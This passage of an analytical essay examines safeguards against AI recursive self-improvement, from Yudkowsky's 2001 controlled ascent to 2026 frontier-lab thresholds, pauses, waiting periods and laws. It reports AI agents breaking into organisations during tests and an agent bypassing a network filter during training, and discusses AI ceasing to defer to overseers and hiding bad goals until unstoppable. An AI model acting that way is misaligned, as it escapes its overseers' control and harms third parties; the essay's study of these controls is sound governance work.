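An AI that trusted all its own proofs could "prove" any rewrite safe, even a disastrous one. It could instead trust only proof systems weaker than its own, but then each successor would have to be weaker than its parent. A chain that starts with 100 levels of trust has none left after 100 successors.

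Even an AI that wanted to preserve a halt might therefore be unable to prove that its successor would preserve it. But this obstacle applies only to AIs that require proof. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that lets a reasoner come to trust its future beliefs without proving them all correct. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) tests changes to its own code instead of proving that they are improvements.

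Tests bring back the risk of error, which builds up over a long series of rewrites, as *Information-Theoretic Limits* showed for safety gates. In a controlled ascent, the AI does not have to prove anything about its successor, because people review the successor first. This helps as long as they can understand what they are reviewing.

### Yudkowsky's later verdict

On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, adding, "I do not share his opinions." That includes *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), although he does not name it or the controlled ascent. A forum commenter, Tiiba, quoted an earlier version of the notice, in which Yudkowsky called most of his old writing "horrifically obsolete". In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a discussion of whether *Creating Friendly AI* was still worth reading, commenters reported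 that he considered it obsolete. One thought the 2004 paper had largely replaced it, while others still valued parts of it.

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper kept a similar halt, but the trigger was now the AI's uncertainty about what people want instead of the number of improvements. If people's wishes were too uncertain or contradictory for a young AI to work out, he wanted it to leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way.

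By 2008 Yudkowsky wanted much more than a makeshift safeguard. He wanted a precise definition of friendliness, a mathematical proof that the initial AI met it, and a theory of what would happen when the AI modified itself. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." The counter does not provide the definition, the proof or the theory, and was never meant to.

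He also changed his mind about what happens when an AI no longer needs to ask people. In 2001 he wrote that the breakdown of most such precautions beyond the Bayesian boundary was "not cause for alarm". His later page for the website Arbital, *Problem of fully updated deference*, describes an AI that defers to people because they know more about its proper goal. Once it has learned all it can from them, it has no reason to defer, even if its designers made a mistake in how it learns. He now saw this as an obstacle to relying on an AI's uncertainty to keep it under human control.

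## How AI developers set thresholds today

Yudkowsky wanted every self-improving system to have a safeguard from the start, before anyone had evidence of danger. The large AI developers instead rely mostly on if-then commitments, under which they add specific protections once their tests find specific capabilities.

The two approaches differ most when nobody knows how dangerous a system is. RSIS stops improving itself if unreviewed changes accumulate, even if nobody has found a dangerous capability. A developer with an if-then commitment continues until somebody finds the specified capability, so this approach depends heavily on how the developer defines that capability and how often it checks for it.

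### What counts as crossing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. It has to beat two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
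- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computers.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity, which may speed up progress by less.

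The policy prescribes no particular test, and the evidence Anthropic has used is weak. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and thought it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions. By August, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models did so well on the best task-based tests that the scores no longer distinguished them.

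Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security research projects, examine its models for bad goals, and log all critical AI development work, using AI to search the logs for problems. It also plans to become better at finding holes in its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them, and to publish its findings subject to outside review. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to act on it. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose.

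None of the five measures slows the system's improvement. The logs come closest to Yudkowsky's counter because they would record the changes his programmers were supposed to review, but the system would keep running however many entries went unread.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* tracks self-improvement alongside biological, chemical and cyber risks. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer assigned to each of them would have in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI must strengthen security at the High level and halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal safety group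 makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees both.

This halt is closer to a controlled ascent than anything Anthropic promises at its own threshold, but the trigger comes late. If "several months" means three, a laboratory working at five times the 2024 pace would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate while establishing that it had crossed the threshold. The superhuman scientist criterion could give an earlier warning, but nobody knows how to recognise such a scientist. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the framework for not defining this scientist or specifying which safeguards would end the halt. It also notes that in the GPT-5.5 system card, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator.

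The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, and a higher level for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at a comparable cost. The higher level calls for stronger security against theft, and Google's internal governance bodies decide how to respond when a model reaches either level. The framework's tests have an "alert threshold" set low enough to warn that a model may reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests.

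Joshua Clymer, Isabella Duan and colleagues proposed a minimum for all developers in the workshop paper *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). Their recommendations apply when AI agents significantly automate AI development or significantly accelerate it:

1. Developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even after automating the work.
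2. They should be able to detect AI agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
3. They should quickly tell their governments about any potentially catastrophic risks that emerge.
4. They should prevent people and AI agents from stealing critical AI software, if rapid self-improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible.

The first of these is the closest to Yudkowsky's purpose. If AI agents change the training process faster than people can understand it, the developer has to either slow down or stop following the recommendation.

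### Margins and testing intervals

A developer that cannot locate the critical threshold can still try to stay well below it. It chooses a measurable proxy, such as a sustained doubling of the speed of progress, and sets a warning level below the level that concerns it. It must then test often enough that no model can go from below the warning level to the level of concern between two tests.

Suppose capability doubles every T months, tests come every I months and new protections take D months to install. The dangerous level must then be higher than the alarm level by a factor of at least

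2^((I + D)/T)

If capability doubles every four months and tests come every six, the dangerous level has to be at least 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times the alarm level, even if protections are ready to switch on. With a smaller margin, a model could score just below the alarm on one test and be past the dangerous level by the next. If the protections take another two months to put in place, the margin has to be at least 4.

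| Capability doubles every | Tests every 3 months | Tests every 6 months | Tests every 6 months, protections 2 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 256 |

The lower rows show why this method is a problem in a takeoff. Developers base the margin on past growth, but a takeoff makes growth faster. A laboratory with a margin of 3 and a six-month testing interval is safe at the growth rate in the top row. If its doubling time falls to two months, it would need to test about every three months, but it won't know this until it notices the change.

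Anthropic tried to use a numerical margin but gave it up. Its 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective computing power, with tests at least every three months. In its account of the first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not confidently predict a model's abilities that far ahead. One round of tests was also three days late. The October 2024 version replaced the buffer with informal estimates and extended the testing interval to six months, because Anthropic thought the shorter deadline led to rushed and worse tests.

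A sixfold buffer would have been enough at Anthropic's illustrative normal rate of 9-fold growth a year, because effective computing power grows threefold in six months at that rate. At the doubled rate of 81-fold a year, it grows ninefold in six months and exceeds the buffer. The 2024 version partly addressed this by also requiring tests after every fourfold rise in effective computing power. That rise takes about seven and a half months at the normal rate and under four at the doubled rate, so tests become more frequent as progress speeds up.

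Version 3.4 again puts the main risk reports on a calendar schedule, with one due every three to six months, and each report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication. The public may therefore be relying on information seven months old just before a new report comes out. If capability doubles every four months, it could have grown 3.4-fold in that time. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a new internal model poses significantly greater risks, which shortens the delay if it decides promptly.

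### Why speed is a poor stand-in for R

If a laboratory's researchers make 100 improvements a month without help from AI, and each improvement leads to half of another, the total settles at 200 a month, with 100 from the researchers and 100 set off by other improvements. AI has doubled the speed of progress and will keep it doubled for as long as people keep working, but R is only 0.5, so there is no runaway growth.

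In this simple case, feedback multiplies the speed of progress by 1/(1 − R), so a twofold acceleration means R is 0.5 and a fivefold acceleration means R is 0.8. On this reading, Anthropic's and Google's trigger of 2 leaves a fair margin below the critical threshold of R = 1, while OpenAI's trigger of 5 leaves a much thinner one. This is one reason to prefer the twofold trigger, which otherwise has no special meaning.

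But the simple case assumes that research never gets harder. If it does, R can pass 1 without any visible acceleration, as in Burtsev's scenario with a recursive gain of 3, and a laboratory watching for a doubling would not detect this.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy explicitly addresses a case in which AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall rate stays constant or falls. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, since the same balance might continue. This is reasonable if the aim is to catch a dramatic takeoff, but the policy could miss a system that is already slightly supercritical, which is the system a developer would most want to know about before it finds a way to make research easier.

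A speed test can also respond too late to a change in R. If extra computers raise R from 0.75 to 1.05, as in the earlier example, a small disturbance grows by less than half a per cent in the following year under Burtsev's formula. Hiring, by contrast, speeds up progress without changing R. Anthropic's condition about the cause of a doubling is meant to exclude such speedups, but it requires someone to work out how much of the speedup AI caused.

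Anthropic concedes that its threshold, meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize". It has also redefined the threshold several times as its models have approached it. The July revision probably brought the threshold closer to R, because the new definition depends on whether acceleration will lead to further acceleration. Still, redefining a threshold while approaching it invites the same suspicion as a team repeatedly raising the limit on its improvements counter.

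### The end of the unconditional pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.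 In other cases, the company says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research and influence the others. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations at the automated-research threshold are much stricter than Anthropic's own plans. They include security that even well-resourced attackers would struggle to defeat, and controls that would stop the company's own chief executive from misusing its models.

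This argument works better for some dangers than for others. If several companies sell equally capable models, withdrawing one of them does little to stop a criminal. But a laboratory can prevent a takeoff from beginning inside it by pausing, whatever its competitors do. The new rule also makes a promised stop least likely in a close race, which is when laboratories learn most from one another. In Burtsev's model of several laboratories, that is also when their combined R may be highest. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, listed the change among reasons to doubt what kind of company Anthropic is. The case for the change depends on how much one laboratory can achieve by pausing alone (see "Why the proposal covers every project").

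### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their training six months after Anthropic withdrew the promise, but neither did so because a model had crossed a self-improvement threshold.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, gives two main reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. There was also early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several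 weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations after Claude models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests.

In September, an OpenAI agent bypassed a network filter during training and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

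These pauses show that a laboratory can stop a frontier training run and restart it later, as a controlled ascent requires. Incidents have the great advantage that people notice them, but they are poor triggers for a takeoff safeguard because a system can improve itself very quickly without breaking into anything. A capable system with bad goals also has a reason to avoid incidents until nobody can stop it.

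An incident may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI had been treating GPT-5.6 as High. When Fortune (2026) asked whether the July attack put the model at the Critical level, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network replied that if it did not, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The article also included the view that, to reach Critical, a model might have to find a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

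OpenAI used a more cautious standard for Astra. In August it announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, and it tightened its controls before it was sure. Anthropic had taken a milder step of the same kind in February. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, but found this increasingly hard to establish and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Applying this standard to recursive self-improvement would come close to Yudkowsky's position. Nobody can calculate where the critical threshold is, so a developer could seldom rule out that a system helping to build its successor had crossed it. The developer would have to keep the protections on all the time.

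### Arguing for safety before training continues

OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which would require a safety case before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways.

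This reverses the default of an if-then commitment. Training stays stopped unless the developer can make the argument, much as RSIS stays stopped until a programmer presses the button. A check during training also happens early enough, before the improvement is complete. By the time a laboratory tests a new model for product release, it may already have used the model in its research.

A strong safety case would resemble the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere by showing that R stays below 1 even under pessimistic assumptions. Nobody yet has the numbers to do this. A developer could more easily argue that its staff would notice a takeoff and could stop it. That argument depends on how good its monitoring is, but a reviewer could at least test it by staging a false alarm.

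The 1946 report came a year after the test it might have prevented. Requiring the safety case first would improve on that. But a safety case can be wrong, and a company that has spent heavily on a training run has a strong interest in accepting its own. OpenAI's proposal also covers only frontier runs, whereas Yudkowsky wanted the safeguard in primitive systems too.

### A threshold crossed by forecast

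In November 2026, Anthropic announced in its stock-market flotation documents that it had met its own threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of these documents. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened to it. On 10 November, it reported that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

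Outsiders had already come close to the same conclusion. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

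The figures do not show that Anthropic has passed the critical threshold. In the simple case above, a speed-up of this size with four fifths of the increase due to AI would put R at about 0.42, or somewhat higher if AI was already helping before October 2025. Anthropic also determined that the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. This is more worrying, because if the company is right, R is rising.

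The words "observe or expect" made the determination possible. Test scores describe research already done, so a developer that waits for them learns of an acceleration late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking the models had not. If they had, Anthropic's determination came almost four months later, which is long enough for another doubling at the rate used in the margin calculation.

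A forecast is available earlier than a measurement but is harder to check. Anthropic has not published the expectations behind its decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is fair, but the redactions leave the public trusting METR's judgement about evidence that almost nobody else can see.

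Some of the protections were ready in advance. Anthropic had launched its ambitious security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished its system for finding holes in its safeguards on 6 October, three months early. The day before its flotation, the company announced that it had activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The policy required Anthropic to stop improving its models only if it had a clear lead or its competitors had strong protections of their own.

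### A waiting period

On 30 November, as a first step towards limiting the speed of AI self-improvement, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws that include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", though Amodei still thought stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own over time.

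In Burtsev's terms, a waiting period lengthens the delay τ but does not change R, so it limits how many successive rounds of improvement can happen in a year. The table assumes that each new model must join the research before the next round can begin.

| Time the rest of a round takes | Rounds a year with no wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
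| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

At a pace of two rounds a year, the 14-day waiting period makes almost no difference. In a fast takeoff, it would cut 365 rounds a year to 24. Any fixed minimum also rules out infinite progress by a finite date, because Ord's condition requires the rounds to become ever shorter. The waiting period therefore slows development little until it is needed, as Yudkowsky intended for his counter. Anthropic adopted this safeguard without having to decide where the critical threshold lies.

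Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work was not satisfactory by then. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. The company used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. These fixes are good evidence that such a delay is useful, and that many security problems had gone unfixed before it.

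In Yudkowsky's controlled ascent, the halt lasts until a person approves the changes, whereas Anthropic's waiting period can end after 14 days without anyone understanding the new model. If a proper review takes 40 days, Anthropic could start using the model in the research 26 days before the reviewers finish. A rule that required both the wait and a completed review would prevent this.

The wait also applies only to new frontier models. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score by rewriting the code around an unchanged language model. A laboratory's existing models could improve their own tools in the same way throughout the 14-day wait.

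## Why the proposal covers every project

A waiting period or an improvements counter restrains only the project that uses it. Yudkowsky wanted a takeoff safeguard in every recursively self-improving system because a takeoff in one project could harm everyone, and nobody could say which project would take off first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly argues that if one state loses control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority, it endangers every other state.

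Yudkowsky imagined a long series of seed AIs passing the human level, each following its own idea of friendliness. Most would be harmless, but a long enough series would eventually include an aggressive AI, which would take whatever the earlier ones were not already defending.

### Twenty projects

Suppose 20 projects each have a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous takeoff, and a safeguard cuts this to 0.1 per cent. If no project has the safeguard, the chance that all 20 avoid disaster is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 per cent, which leaves about an 18 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

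| Projects with the safeguard | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% |
| 10 | 10.5% |
| 15 | 6.3% |
| 19 | 2.9% |
| 20 | 2.0% |

When 15 projects have the safeguard, the five without it contribute about 5 percentage points of risk, and the other 15 contribute about 1.5. A quarter of the projects therefore account for more than three quarters of the remaining risk.

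A tenfold cut is a generous assumption for a makeshift safeguard like Yudkowsky's. If the safeguard prevented one disaster in a hundred, universal adoption would lower the total risk only from 18.2 to 18.0 per cent.

The assumption of equal chances matters too. If three leading projects each had a 5 per cent chance of disaster and the other 17 each had a 0.1 per cent chance, the total chance would be 15.7 per cent. Protecting only the three leaders would cut it to 3.2 per cent, and protecting the other 17 as well would cut it to 1.7 per cent. The case for including small projects is therefore strongest if a takeoff could start almost anywhere, as Yudkowsky thought plentiful computing power would eventually allow.

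The calculation also assumes that the projects are independent, meaning that a takeoff in one does not make a takeoff in another more likely. But real projects share methods, chips and staff. At the opposite extreme, a single discovery might set off all 20 takeoffs or none. Without safeguards, the total chance of disaster would then be 1 per cent instead of 18, but safeguards would also do much less good. If each failed one time in ten, independently of the rest, a discovery that set off all 20 takeoffs would get past at least one safeguard 88 per cent of the time, so a safeguard against a shared discovery has to be far more reliable than one against isolated accidents.

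### Acting alone

Anthropic dropped its promise of an unconditional pause partly because a careful developer that stops alone may fall behind. In the table, though, the first project to adopt the safeguard lowers the total risk by 0.7 percentage points, and the last lowers it by 0.9. Each project removes most of its own share of the risk whatever the others do, so the others' refusal is a poor reason for a project not to adopt the safeguard.

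Acting alone helps less if it makes the other projects more dangerous. Suppose a project slows down and its rivals hurry to take its customers. If each rival's chance of disaster rises from 1 per cent to just 1.05 per cent, the whole benefit disappears. But a slower project also gives its rivals fewer discoveries to copy, which might slow them too. The case for acting alone depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

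In 2001, Yudkowsky wanted a controlled ascent to be fast enough that a project that ignored safety would gain no significant advantage. A laboratory with a six-month lead can spend two months on a review and stay ahead, but one with a one-month lead cannot. If all the leading projects stop at similar limits, each can take longer over its review without falling behind. Wide adoption therefore makes each safeguard more useful, as well as protecting more projects.

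He did not expect safety to slow a project much. He thought even an all-out effort to build superhuman AI would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on friendliness, so differences in funding and talent would matter more than the time a careless project saved. He saw an exception for projects with enough computing power to develop AI by directed evolution, a form of automated trial and error, instead of careful design. Safety might then take up most of the programmers' time, and a project that skimped on it would finish first. He thought humanity might survive with ten leading projects in that situation, "but not a hundred".

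If each project independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping to the rules, the chance that they all do is about 60 per cent with ten projects and 0.6 per cent with a hundred. Modern developers rely heavily on large-scale training, which seems closer to his exception than to the hand-designed AI he expected.

### Whether one takeoff would harm everyone

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, doubts that a takeoff would quickly endanger everyone. He argues that a superintelligent system can cause a fast catastrophe only if it already has the knowledge it needs or gains it quickly, turns that knowledge into control over something dangerous, and then misuses it. If the system has to learn from physical experiments, it may wait months or years for results, however intelligent it is.

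Luuk tested this with simulated agents that make discoveries by trying out hypotheses. More intelligent agents choose better hypotheses, but a given test takes the same time for every agent. In a purely digital setting, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the 100 hypotheses also needed slow authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast.

The result depends heavily on the fixed testing time. A real AI system might run many experiments at once or replace some of them with calculations. Luuk accepts that the protection is weakest in purely digital work, which includes much of AI research. His argument is therefore better evidence of a delay between takeoff and disaster than of a slow takeoff.

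His remedy does have one advantage over the counter, because a company that checks every DNA order can refuse dangerous orders from any AI, including one whose makers installed no safeguard.

### Laboratories that learn from one another

As the earlier example of two laboratories showed, a field can be supercritical even if every laboratory in it is subcritical. Burtsev represents the links with a reproduction matrix, a table of how many further improvements each laboratory's work causes in every laboratory. In that example, where the numbers were 0.7 at home and 0.4 in the other laboratory, the matrix is

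```
             from A   from B
    in A      0.7      0.4
    in B      0.4      0.7
```

Burtsev divides the feedback in each row by the hardening that the receiving laboratory faces, as in the formula for a single R. A laboratory's next round of improvements is the sum across its row, with each number multiplied by the last round from the laboratory in that column. If A starts with 100 improvements and B with none, those 100 lead to 70 more in A and 40 in B. In the following round, A gets 0.7 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 65 and B gets 0.4 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 56.

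| Round | A | B | Total | A, if it were isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 40 | 110 | 70 |
| 2 | 65 | 56 | 121 | 49 |
| 3 | 68 | 65 | 133 | 34 |
| 4 | 74 | 73 | 146 | 24 |
| 5 | 81 | 80 | 161 | 17 |

The total grows by a factor of 1.1 in each round. This factor is the spectral radius of the matrix, and it serves as the reproduction number of the whole network. Burtsev proves, for the case without delays, that small improvements die out when the spectral radius is below 1 and grow when it is above 1.

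Two subcritical laboratories become supercritical together when the product of the two transfers between them exceeds the product of their reproduction numbers' shortfalls from 1. Here, the product of the transfers is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the product of the shortfalls is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Sharing can sustain growth only if some of the benefit returns to the laboratory that shared. If B learned from A but gave nothing back, the product of the transfers would be zero and the network's reproduction number would be 0.7.

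With many laboratories, the links between them can be much weaker. Suppose each improvement at one of 20 laboratories causes 0.7 more in its own laboratory and 0.02 in each of the other 19. The network's reproduction number is 0.7 + 19 × 0.02 = 1.08. If one laboratory stops, the number falls only to 1.06. Five must stop to bring it below 1, at which point it is 0.98.

A race between countries need not produce the strongest loop. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, rival blocs put in 20 per cent more research effort than in his reference case, but an improvement takes a year to speed up research. Each bloc is subcritical alone, but their combined reproduction number starts at about 1.15. They reach AGI after 9.0 years, about nine months before the freely sharing laboratories described earlier, but then take about four and a half years to reach ASI. The sharing laboratories take 2.8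 years to make that step, with a third less effort.

A safeguard that measures only a laboratory's own feedback would miss growth of this kind. An improvements counter would do better because it counts changes regardless of their cause. In the two-laboratory example, A's counter would eventually stop A, provided it included the methods and tools A had borrowed.

But it would stop only A. With two laboratories, that would be enough, because B alone is subcritical. With 20, the other 19 would continue to set off improvements in one another. Noticing this would require figures from all of them, and halting it would require several to stop at the same time. Neither is likely without cooperation or a legal duty.

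### Persuasion or law

In 2001, Yudkowsky preferred persuasion. He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to solve the problem of friendliness. A review board could help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board. Even then, the board might do more harm by imposing its ideas on the others.

He also expected legislators to choose the wrong rules. Nearly every mandatory feature he had heard suggested was supposed to be "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", as if the AI were a prisoner trying to escape. Someone who thought of AI this way might see a feature that lets it correct its goals as a loophole and ban it.

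His third argument concerned verification. Guidelines for nanotechnology recommended that self-replicating devices encrypt their blueprints. An inspector could check this fairly easily, and could check for some features of a goal system with more difficulty. But no inspector could establish that the programmers had avoided fooling themselves when they explained their values to the AI. He compared a law requiring this to one requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into separate, well-defined parts. Programmers who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular.

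He thought a complete ban was even less workable. As computers improved, AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, and eventually of a lone hacker. He worried that people would prefer a small chance of escaping all danger to a larger chance of surviving a moderate one. For example, a policy with a 5 per cent chance of removing the danger and a 95 per cent chance of leaving a 90 per cent risk of extinction carries an overall risk of 85.5 per cent. That is far worse than a policy that leaves a 20 per cent risk, though it may sound more hopeful.

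Yudkowsky's alternative was to support projects that took safety seriously and to help the others. He hoped the Singularity Institute would employ a "Friendship Evangelist" who did none of the Institute's programming and could therefore sign other projects' confidentiality agreements. Persuasion can do some good as soon as one project agrees, whereas a law does nothing until its supporters have enough power to pass it.

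Hibbard replied in 2003 that safe AI needed politics, because the researchers would not be the ones deciding what AI was for. Wealthy organisations would get the researchers' ideas by reading their published work, hiring them or buying the work. Governments might seize the work and forbid its publication, as he said they had done with cryptography research in the 1970s. The most powerful AI would run on $5 billion computers, not on a researcher's $5,000 desktop. Companies would build it to make profits, and governments would build it to gain political and military power.

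He therefore wanted a public movement strong enough to make elected governments regulate AI, as they already regulate dangerous products and pollution. He accused the institute of contempt for democracy and warned that movements which claim to serve humanity while despising ordinary people cause misery when they gain power. He drafted an enforceable rule when the institute asked for one.

Hibbard was right about who would build the most powerful AI. He also identified a gap in Yudkowsky's first argument, because a researcher may know that a project should slow down but be unable to slow it. Yudkowsky's argument about verification still applies to laws about an AI's goals or its makers' intentions. It is much weaker against a law requiring a counter, which resembles the encrypted blueprint. An inspector could raise the count artificially and see whether the system stopped.

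Yudkowsky later abandoned his opposition to government action. In their 2025 book, he and Soares called for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

### Laws and accords

Transformer's essay *When AI starts writing itself* lists the EU's AI Act among official documents that highlight AI building better AI as a key concern. The act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of the most capable ones, and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to regulators, even if they publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. But the act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, which is when a takeoff inside a laboratory might begin.

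California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state so learns something about the risks before a model is released, but it relies heavily on what the developers report. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers large frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

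None of these laws requires a takeoff safeguard, and their computing thresholds exclude most small projects. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, improved its own code without training a model. A primitive program like RSIS would be even further below the thresholds. Excluding them is reasonable if only the largest developers could cause a takeoff, but Yudkowsky wanted every project covered.

The US government has relied mainly on voluntary measures. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 created a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before public release. A takeoff inside a laboratory could happen before the developer shares the model.

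On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is not legally enforceable and does not bind companies that have not signed. Trump said that day that the companies were "really going to be policing each other", according to Common Dreams in *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*.

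The same article quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the people advancing AI. Yudkowsky made much the same argument in 2001. But by the time Johnson spoke, many of the people advancing AI were asking the government for help.

### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warned that automated research might advance AI faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

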